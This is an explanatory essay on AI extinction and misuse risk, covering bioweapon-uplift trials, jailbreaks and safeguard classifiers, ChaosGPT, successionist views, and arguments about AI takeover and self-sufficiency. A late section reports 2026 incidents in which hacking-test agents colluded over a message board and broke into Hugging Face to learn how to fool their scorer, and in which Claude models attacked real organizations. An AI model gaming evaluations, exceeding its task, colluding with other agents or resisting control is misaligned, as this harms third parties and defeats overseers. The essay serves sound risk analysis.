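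The novices may have gained so little from AI partly because its advice was often wrong. Joe Torres, a senior author on the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Homeland Security Newswire lists a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, an American research organization, that also found frequent wrong advice in the participants' chat records. Better models could fix that more easily than they could teach manual skill, so the trial may understate what AI can do now. No comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

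Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial was easier than a real attack would be, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project.

### What the developers say

AI companies judge for themselves how much uplift a model provides and whether it has crossed a danger threshold. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Hong's interval includes a doubling but not quite a tripling, though the two sets of tests measured different things. Because of its own results, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. By January 2026, Amodei thought models without safeguards were probably close to being able to help someone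 with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. In its system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, OpenAI treats it as having "High" capability in biology, its label for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had first applied the label to an earlier model as a precaution, without definite proof that the model could give such help. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, Anthropic kept that model under the protections it had introduced for Opus 4. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached a higher threshold, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes.

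AI companies have a reason to overstate the danger of misuse, since doing so advertises how capable their models are, and a reason to understate it, since they can then sell the models with fewer restrictions. Outsiders can't easily check the companies' assessments, because many of the tests are kept secret to avoid helping attackers.

### Whether safeguards leak

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found jailbreaks, which are ways to get round the refusals. Amodei admits that people can jailbreak every model. Anthropic therefore runs a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons. For some models, the classifier accounts for nearly 5% of running costs. Not every company has one, and Amodei worries that competition will tempt those that do to save money by removing it.

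SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report in which several biologists who test chatbots for AI companies described getting detailed advice that should have been blocked. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Its maker then added safeguards, which he considered insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers contained public information and would not enable real harm. Experts also said an attack would still take a great deal of skill.

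One dangerous answer from an AI model may not help an attacker much. Amodei is more concerned about weeks of advice covering many obscure steps. Suppose a project needs answers to five dangerous requests, and a filter lets through one in ten, with each failure independent of the others. Someone who asked each question once would get all five answers only once in 100,000 attempts. But a "universal" jailbreak, which works on many kinds of request, would let all five through. An attacker can also repeat a question, though that gives the company more chances to notice. And a filter on a company's servers can't block requests to a model that anyone can download and run at home.

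Other defences don't depend on the chatbot. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check their customers and orders. In January 2026 Amodei complained that no federal rule required these checks. Homeland Security Newswire lists a report that the American government has since imposed new rules. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* cites RAND's warning that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI.

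### Forecasts of an epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The respondents estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain levels of ability.

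The median expert's starting estimate was 0.3% a year. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. At constant annual rates, these estimates come to about 3%, 12% and 4% over ten years.

Righetti models only deliberate attacks by individuals or very small groups, and counts only epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people. He assumes a smaller advance, in which AI enables another 10% of science and technology graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, but he also assumes that AI helps them plan an attack.

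| Source of estimate | Event | Yearly chance at baseline | After the AI advance | With safeguards as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% |
| Righetti | Lone attacker's epidemic, at least 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% | no single figure |
| Median of Righetti's reviewers | Same as above | 0.1% | 0.6% | no single figure |

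Righetti's range for the chance after the AI advance is 0.15% to 13%, so his central figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily. In his model, the number of people able to make and use a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because most of the newcomers are people he considers less likely than biologists to try.

The survey covered "human-caused" epidemics, which could start with an attack or an accident, and its published summary doesn't separate the two. The difference between the experts' 0.3% and Righetti's baseline of 0.15% doesn't measure the risk from accidents, because the two estimates use different death tolls and the survey's figure also includes attacks by states and large groups. These forecasts give reasons to worry about deliberate attacks but can't show that attacks are more likely than accidents.

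Righetti's estimates are for events much smaller than extinction. The central estimate for an epidemic that takes off is 2.5 million deaths, and the upper estimate is 10 million, or about one person in 800 worldwide. Amodei likewise writes mainly about attacks that could kill millions. His main example of something that might kill everyone is mirror life, which he thinks only an AI far more capable than today's could help someone create.

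Most of the survey's experts thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. The median expert had said that this would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. However, the test score may not be that good a guide to danger, because in Hong's trial, models that did very well on tests gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory.

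The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* later asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a repeat of Hong's trial found a fivefold uplift. They judged that an outbreak would be only twice as likely. They apparently don't expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory skill, perhaps because an attacker would still need a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught.

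### What people have used AI for

Most known misuse of AI so far has been for money or secrets. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated fakes of his colleagues. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000 not to publish it. The company also reported that North Koreans had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American firms, earning money for their government. That November, it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases.

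All these people needed the world to go on. An extortionist needs victims who can pay, and a spy needs a government that wants the secrets. These cases are good evidence for premise 2 of the dependence argument as applied to ordinary criminals and governments, but much weaker evidence about rare exceptions. Even if there were a thousand frauds for every attempt at mass murder, that one attempt could do more harm than all the frauds together. The record also consists mainly of cases that companies or the police noticed and chose to make public.

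A few violent people have also used chatbots. In January 2025 an American soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT about explosives. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Federal investigators said the man who bombed the Palm Springs fertility clinic had also asked an AI chat program about explosives. He looked forward to the end of life on Earth and had an AI to consult, which makes him close to the person Amodei fears, but he built a bomb, not a biological weapon. Neither case shows that AI gave the attacker an ability he would otherwise have lacked.

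### Telling an AI to destroy humanity

In April 2023 an anonymous user gave an AI system the goal of destroying humanity. The user ran Auto-GPT, a program that let a language model work through a task in steps by repeatedly feeding its output back to it, and named this version ChaosGPT. Its other goals included controlling humanity through manipulation and attaining immortality. ChaosGPT searched the web for information on powerful weapons, made notes about a Soviet hydrogen bomb and posted threats on Twitter. Twitter suspended the account, and the program did no known harm.

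The user may have meant it as a joke or a warning. The listed goals don't describe a consistent wish for extinction, since controlling humanity would require people to survive. The episode shows that somebody will type such an instruction when doing so is easy and seems unlikely to work, which is a reason to expect some users to do it as a joke and others to mean it. A more capable system might not distinguish between the two, and if it carried out a joke, the user would have destroyed the world by accident.

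ChaosGPT failed mainly because the AI of 2023 was bad at long tasks. Amodei cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, could do tasks that take a human about four hours with 50% reliability. Later models can do longer tasks.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, discussed a hypothetical autonomous AI more intelligent than humans in his May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. He argued that if people knew how to build such an AI and the means to do so were widely available, one person who wanted to destroy humanity might be able to do it by giving the AI that goal.

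His argument goes further than Amodei's, because the attacker wouldn't need to learn a skill or do any laboratory work. Software agents could also replace human accomplices, which would remove a protection that Kallenborn and Ackerman rely on, the difficulty of finding people who want everyone dead. The agents wouldn't need to share the attacker's ideology, and they wouldn't report the plan to the police unless their makers had designed them to.

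But one malicious person would rarely be the only one with a powerful AI. Governments, companies and billions of other people could use similar systems to find and stop an attack. If the defenders had better AI and far more computers, one hostile instruction might achieve very little. Bengio's conclusion therefore depends on how much easier it is to destroy than to defend. Amodei shares Sotos's doubt that defences against disease would keep up, but he is more hopeful about defence against cyberattacks.

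Solving misalignment wouldn't remove the danger of deliberate misuse. An AI that did exactly what its user wanted would help Bengio's attacker carry out the attack. It would be safer in this case if it refused, but its makers would have to give it limits that no user could remove.

### People who would welcome a successor

Some people who work on AI say they would accept, or even welcome, the replacement of humans by machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Robot* (1999) that intelligent machines could displace humans from existence rather quickly. This prospect didn't greatly alarm him, because he regarded the machines as humanity's "mind children". He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

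In 2023 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the method by which AI systems learn from rewards, wrote that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". The founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement for faster technological progress, wrote in 2022 that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Daniel Faggella, who writes about the future of AI, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should prefer that it, rather than humanity, shape the future. He doubts that a race between companies would produce one and favours international coordination.

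None of them proposes killing anyone, and someone who thinks humans will eventually give way to machines may want the change to be slow and peaceful. Unlike the omnicidal people Torres describes, they hope for a future full of thought and achievement. Like the radical environmentalists, they need a world but not necessarily one with people in it, so premise 2 gives them no selfish reason to keep humanity alive after they and the people they love have died.

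Sutton and Moravec are also poor examples of Amodei's disturbed loner, because they are successful scientists. A researcher at a leading AI company who shared their views would not need a chatbot to supply the skill. Such a person might not attack anyone but might take fewer precautions, believing that the machines would be worthy heirs even if people lost control of them. Nobody knows reliably how many AI researchers think this way.

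A researcher might knowingly help to replace humanity with machines that he hopes will flourish. Whether the result would count as deliberate could depend on what the machines were like. If they flourished as he had hoped, he would have ended the human world on purpose. If they felt nothing and pursued something worthless, he would have accepted the loss of humanity for a successor that never existed, and the loss of everything he valued would be a mistake.

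## Misaligned AI: unintended by its makers, chosen by the system

Most AI developers don't hope that machines will replace humanity. But a company could build an AI that everyone there expected to be helpful, and the AI could then kill people because their deaths served an aim nobody had meant to give it. Whether that would be destruction on purpose depends on whose purpose counts. The makers would have pressed a button they misunderstood, as Yudkowsky feared. The AI would have chosen the killing as a means to its aim, so Critch and Tsimerman would call the deaths intentional and attribute the intent to the AI.

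An AI has an aim, in the sense used here, if it selects actions according to their likely effects. It doesn't have to hate anybody or feel anything. A chess program gives up a knight when that improves its chance of winning, and an opponent can predict this without deciding whether the program wants to win.

### Builders who think they understand

In his 2008 chapter on AI, Yudkowsky wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He thought they would do this partly because people predict other minds by imagining themselves in the same position, which works only for minds like their own. He describes a 1996 study by Barrett and Keil in which participants firmly said that God could be in more than one place at once. But when they retold stories in which God saved people from drowning, they described him as in one place, doing one thing at a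 time. Another group heard the same stories about "Uncomp", an imaginary superintelligent computer with sensors covering the whole Earth, and made the same mistake, but less strongly.

A builder could therefore sincerely say that an AI need not think like a person, and still expect it to stop where a decent person would. The study is only indirect evidence for this, since retelling a story is very different from engineering. Today's AI models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so comparisons with people may work better for them than for the systems Yudkowsky had in mind, or the models may just sound more like people.

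In 2025 he took a starker position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. Their thesis, which the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped quotes, applies to any group anywhere that builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.

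In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that not knowing how to make an AI friendly was deadly only if the builders thought they knew. According to the 2025 book, building the AI is deadly whatever the builders believe. Many developers now admit that they don't fully understand their systems and might lose control of them. Yudkowsky once treated this awareness as the safe condition, but these developers keep building.

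A critique on the legal website Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Justifying a title as blunt as the book's would take confident answers to all three, though the risk can be serious with much less certainty.

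### From an unwanted aim to a harmful means

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning about how such an AI would behave. It is hard to specify exactly what people want, as King Midas found when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Whatever aim the AI ends up with, it will have a better chance of success if it stays in operation, keeps its aim unchanged, acquires resources and becomes more capable. Theorists call these instrumental goals. If people notice that its aim is wrong and try to shut the AI down or correct it, they threaten those goals, and the AI resists. An AI much better than people at planning and persuasion would probably win.

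The theory of instrumental goals is very close to the dependence argument. Yudkowsky's paragraph about villains relies on the fact that people need a world to achieve almost any goal, and the theory relies on the fact that achieving almost any goal takes energy, materials and time. But a corporation has to keep its customers and workers alive because it depends on them, while an AI that needs matter and energy may have a reason to take them from the people using them.

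Some critics doubt that such an AI would ever exist. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values such as the wrongness of killing everyone. An AI that learned from human writing would know about those values, but it might not act on them. Con artists, for example, understand what their victims value and still harm them. Mitchell could still be right if training also instils some concern for people, and the behaviour of real systems is better evidence on that than either side's intuition.

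### What an AI would need people for

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because people run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the chips. Premise 2 of the dependence argument therefore applies especially strongly to such an AI, since it would need living people to achieve nearly any goal.

AI systems could stop needing humans. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by Ajeya Cotra of METR in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes a population of AI systems that could survive and keep growing without people. Her test is whether the AIs could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build new power stations. They would also have to cope with surprises such as solar storms and pollution from their own factories.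 Until AIs can do all this, any AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. Cotra says today's systems clearly can't, but she thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about this forecast. Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots for years.

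| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will be self-sufficient | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never |
| What holds robots back | Mostly their "brains" | Also their hands, energy use, reliability and cost of repair |
| Skills that nobody has written down | AI could learn them through training, or by trial and error | Restarting the world's chip factories without their staff might take decades |
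| How many people a nearly self-sufficient AI would still need | Perhaps thousands | Probably tens of millions |

Lee points out that delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still haven't. However clever a robot is, it is of little use if its elbow motor wears out every week. Clara Collier, who interviewed both Lee and Cotra, replies that companies have a much stronger financial reason to automate chip factories than lunch delivery, and Cotra agrees. Cotra also mentions that a very capable AI could bypass humanoid robots by directing laboratory research and developing tiny machines that copy themselves. Neither Lee nor Cotra can point to a record of successful forecasts on anything similar, but even Cotra's view implies that AI will need people for some years.

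The last row of the table matters most for the dependence argument. An AI that needs workers has a reason to keep those workers alive, but not everybody else. Even 80 million workers would be only 1% of the present population. The workers also wouldn't have to be free. Lee thinks an AI could run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as it tells them, and that it could do this a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people would refuse. Humanity would survive in that world, but if the arrangement became permanent, it would still be an existential catastrophe.

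An AI might also act before it was fully self-sufficient. It wouldn't need a working chip factory when people died if it had enough chips and electricity to last until it could build one. Waiting would be risky because people might switch it off or build a rival. But if it overestimated what its robots could do, it would kill everyone and then stop working, having mistakenly destroyed the world it needed. Yudkowsky's conclusion would then apply to the AI as well as its makers.

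An AI's need for people restrains it only if its aim extends far enough into the future. An AI whose only aim is to complete a task by Friday doesn't need people to keep the power stations running on Saturday. Instrumental goals don't change this, because staying in operation is useful only while the AI has something left to do.

### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

An AI that no longer needed people would have one less reason to spare them, but that alone wouldn't give it a reason to kill them. In the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares tries to supply such a reason for an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity.

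Soares gives two reasons why an indifferent AI would kill people. The first is that living things contain a lot of energy, which the AI would use for whatever it was trying to do. The Sun has vastly more, but the AI could take both, and if it surrounded the Sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze even if nobody touched the people on it. The second is that a humanity that had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival. Soares thinks that killing people would be easier than watching them forever.

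Trade would not necessarily save humanity, though some people hope it would. The theory of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can specialize in what it gives up least to make. But *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this holds only under certain conditions. A party that can take what it wants, or force others to produce it, doesn't need to trade. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives the related example of horses, which people sent to glue factories when their work was no longer worth their hay.

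Suppose a person's work is worth 10 units a day to an AI, and the land and energy keeping that person alive would yield 1,000 units if machines used them (the figures are invented). The AI would gain far more by taking the land and energy than by trading with the person. Human work might be worth even less than 10 units. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that a human and a chess program together now play worse than the program alone. But chess is a narrow game with fixed rules, and human help may stay useful much longer in Lee's examples of crawl spaces and telephone poles.

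Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares in the comments. He agrees that an AI takeover could kill billions of people, but puts the chance at about 50%, not 99%. He estimates that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would outweigh losses this small. Humans would willingly spend a trillionth of their income, about $100 a year for the whole species, on many things they barely care about. Another commenter added that several AI guards for every person would also take negligible resources, which weakens Soares's point about rivals.

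By the same reasoning, a slight preference against people would be enough to kill them. Christiano also thinks war is more likely to cause extinction than indifference is. If several AI systems were fighting one another, being a few days faster could decide the winner, so none of them could risk slowing down to protect the human habitat. A weaker AI might kill many people during a takeover because it had no gentler way to stop them interfering. Like the leaders of states that threaten nuclear war, these AIs would not seek destruction for its own sake.

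Soares replied that he expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would leave little time for such wars. He also thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as making it safe. An AI that cared about something resembling humans might replace them with improved copies. His own example of horses supports both sides to some extent. Their numbers fell dramatically after cars made most of them unnecessary, but many are still alive because some people like them.

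Another commenter estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes the chance of extinction after a takeover one in three. The commenter later added that both outcomes now seemed notably less likely. Nobody can test such figures, and they don't include the chance of a takeover itself. Even if people survived, they might not be safe. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers a future in which a superintelligence keeps humanity alive but leaves it without power over the wider world, which many people would call permanent ruin.

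### The dispute over the word "accident"

Writers on AI often divide its dangers into accidents and misuse, and they put misaligned AI under accidents. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objects that "accident" suggests something unpredictable and so excuses the people responsible, who should have known better and in some cases did. He also objects to "misuse", because it suggests a villain who got exactly what he wanted. Krueger accepts that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but he thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will trade some risk of extinction for a large personal benefit. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, he blames the structure of incentives, and he compares the problem to climate change.

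Many of the replies defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it implies no particular person or company did wrong. Steven Byrnes noted that the official commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, assigned plenty of blame. He wanted a simple way to tell newcomers that the people who switched on the AI didn't want everyone to die, because newcomers tend to assume the danger comes from people who do. *Proposal*, another online post, recommends calling the danger "accident risk" for much the same reason.

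Evan Murphy suggested the terms "recklessness" or "gross negligence". Rob Bensinger replied that a researcher who heard this would conclude that he wasn't at fault, because he didn't feel reckless at work. If someone built an AI to make himself dictator but failed to control it, and it killed everyone, Bensinger would call the result an accident despite the builder's terrible intentions. His reason is that what people want to do with an AI doesn't matter if they can't control it.

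Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident". That is true of the chairman in Knobe's experiment, who knew that his programme would harm the environment, but less clearly true of an AI company, which knows only that a catastrophe might happen. The dispute is partly about tone, and both sides expect developers who don't want a disaster to risk one anyway. The Model Penal Code calls this recklessness if the risk is substantial and nothing justifies it, and Murphy uses the same term.

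### Developers who publish the odds

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was probably about 10% or 20%. Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". His figure includes outcomes short of extinction and covers the whole industry, not just Anthropic.

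These men are therefore much closer to the man who presses the button for a prize after working out the odds than to Yudkowsky's confident builders. Musk's range includes one in six, the chance of being shot in Russian roulette, so the risk is substantial by any ordinary standard, and they know it. Whether they are reckless depends on whether something justifies taking that risk.

Their usual defence is that somebody else would build powerful AI anyway, and less safely. Anthropic has described its work as a bet of this kind. The defence makes sense only if taking part lowers the total risk. Let *t* be the chance of catastrophe if the company takes part, *u* the chance if others build the technology without it, and *q* the chance that they would build it. Stopping leaves a risk of *qu*, so taking part is safer only if *t* is less than *qu*. If *t* is 20% and *u* is 25%, *q* has to be more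 than 80%. If the company's presence also speeds up its rivals and raises *t* to 25%, taking part is at best as safe as stopping, and only if the others are certain to go ahead.

Any one company can probably claim a high *q*, since its rivals show little sign of stopping. But *q* is high for each company because the others continue, and it would fall sharply if they all stopped at once. So the defence could excuse each company separately even though together they ran an enormous risk that none of them needed to run, much as in the racing model. Each company also has to judge its own carefulness, and at most one can be the most careful.

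The Model Penal Code generally allows people to do harm to avoid a greater harm. But someone who recklessly helped to create the dilemma cannot use this defence when charged with a crime of recklessness. Under a similar rule, a company that joined a race reluctantly and late would have a better case than one that started it.

A company that considers itself responsible may fear deliberate misuse and want to be first, so that it can build defences before criminals or hostile states get the same technology. If it cuts its precautions to get there, its fear of misuse makes an accident more likely.

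### What AI agents did in 2026

For years, the argument about misaligned AI relied mainly on thought experiments. In 2026, AI companies reported real break-ins by AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own.

The largest attack began in July, when OpenAI ran a test that measures how well agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone on its own task and prove success by retrieving hidden data. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

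Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They read or sampled more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the hidden data without doing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they had got the data, and they hoped that files at Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer.

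OpenAI hadn't included any such check, so the agents could have submitted the data on the first night and received full marks. They broke into a real company to solve a problem that didn't exist, so both the makers and the agents were wrong about what their actions would do.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the research on cheating to help them all, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some hours soon took part, though some perhaps only briefly. At least one judged the activity malicious and refused. This is fairly direct evidence that an AI can know human values and still not act on them, though breaking into a company is far less serious than killing people.

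Some agents, usually those with little time left, also agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. If an AI behaved like this on a larger scale, its need for power stations and engineers might not restrain it, as long as it expected other copies to carry on.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and read most of the material using AI tools that were often unreliable. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators didn't examine whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, so their findings don't show the most harm such agents might accept.

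They also didn't assess OpenAI's precautions, but the dates make it harder to call the attack a pure accident. In late June an agent gained administrator access to the internal system that the agents later used for their messages. Heavy traffic from agents made that system fail on 4 July. OpenAI paused a number of tests, fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within a day, agents were leaving each other messages again. OpenAI has since said that agents had been doing this in training since May. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra says her personal view is that the attack was a major warning and might be the last one.

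Anthropic also disclosed cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations during hacking tests that it had set up incorrectly. The models were apparently trying to complete the exercises they had been given, so the makers' mistake explains more of the harm here than in OpenAI's case.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour in a simulation where no real organization could be harmed. In some runs, an OpenAI model given a limited task went on to attack simulated targets outside that task.

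All three cases came from tests of hacking ability, which developers and governments run largely because they fear people will misuse AI. As with the biodefence laboratories, a precaution against deliberate harm created new opportunities for accidental harm. The tests also make the record unrepresentative, because an agent assigned to break into computers is much more likely to break into the wrong one than an agent booking flights.

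None of these agents showed any sign of trying to destroy Hugging Face, let alone humanity. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test. But Soares's argument doesn't require an AI to aim for destruction, only to treat other people's losses as unimportant next to its task, and about 700 agents treated one company's losses that way.

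## Whether an unplanned disaster would kill everyone

OpenAI's agents broke into one company, and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed people near one military plant. Accidents like these end when their cause runs out or people respond, and so far all have ended long before killing everyone.

Someone can therefore accept all of Yudkowsky's claims about psychology and still reject his conclusion. Perhaps almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and most disasters are mistakes. But a person who wanted everyone dead would have a reason to go after the survivors, and that motive is missing when a laboratory leaks by accident. Deliberate attacks could then cause fewer disasters than accidents do but still be the more likely cause of extinction.

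### How often and how deadly

Humans are hard to wipe out. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. He points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

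An example with invented figures shows how a rare kind of disaster could be the main cause of extinction. A "disaster" here is an event that kills at least 100 million people.

| Cause | Disasters per 1,000 years | Chance that one kills everyone | Expected extinctions per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Attack with a limited aim | 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0009 |
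| Attack meant to kill everyone | 0.1 | 1 in 5 | 0.02 |

Accidents cause 91% of the disasters but only about a third of the risk of extinction. Attacks meant to kill everyone cause fewer than 1% of the disasters but nearly two thirds of the risk. Attacks with a limited aim are in a separate row because most attackers, including Aum Shinrikyo, have wanted some people to survive, so an attack of this kind would kill everyone only by mistake.

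The ranking is fragile, though. If an accident had a one in 500 chance of killing everyone instead of one in 1,000, accidents would be as likely to cause extinction as the attackers who wanted it, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those two figures.

The example also assumes that an attacker who wants extinction is 200 times as likely to cause it as an accident is, and most of that advantage would have to come from persistence. Suppose a disaster leaves 100 isolated groups of survivors, and each year an attacker has a 20% chance of finding and killing each group. After 20 years, a given group has only about a 1% chance of being alive, but there is a 69% chance that at least one of the 100 is. After 40 years, the chance that at least one is alive falls to about 1%. The arithmetic is the same as for the destruction buttons, except that here the large number of people makes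 survival more likely.

A human attacker would have to continue the search for decades in a ruined world, probably without the fuel, factories and helpers he started with. A one in five chance of success therefore seems too high for any human group, but a machine that didn't depend on people might succeed.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Vermeer led a RAND study of this problem, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with an engineer and a mathematician. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try. They tried to disprove their starting hypothesis, that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only scenarios in which every human died, which excluded those that ended in the collapse of society.

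The team examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer argues that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The team thought present safeguards would stop an AI from causing a launch, but added that this could change if governments gave AI a part in nuclear decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026).

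A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* is less confident that people would survive a nuclear war. In October 2026 it assessed 17 threats to health over the next 75 years. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports its conclusion that nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, particularly to make biological weapons, could lead to extinction. A nuclear war would kill mainly through famine during a nuclear winter. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes a warning that the likelihood of both dangers "remains low". The commission may therefore disagree only slightly with RAND, since Vermeer says only that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

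RAND's team could not rule out extinction by disease. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, because an AI would have to reach them and kill them some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's judgement that by then the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

The third danger came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make all of Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, though they were unsure what AI would add. Anyone who tried to release that much gas would have to hide a very large industrial project from inspectors.

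Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need all of the following to succeed:

- an objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The first condition requires intent. Vermeer writes that "none of our AI-initiated extinction scenarios could happen by accident". The intent could be a person's, since the team also considered human attackers who use AI as a tool.

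This supports the objection to Yudkowsky, but only for the three dangers the team examined. The team looked for ways an AI could use them to kill everyone, and such a search will mostly find deliberate plans. It could easily miss an accident involving some other danger.

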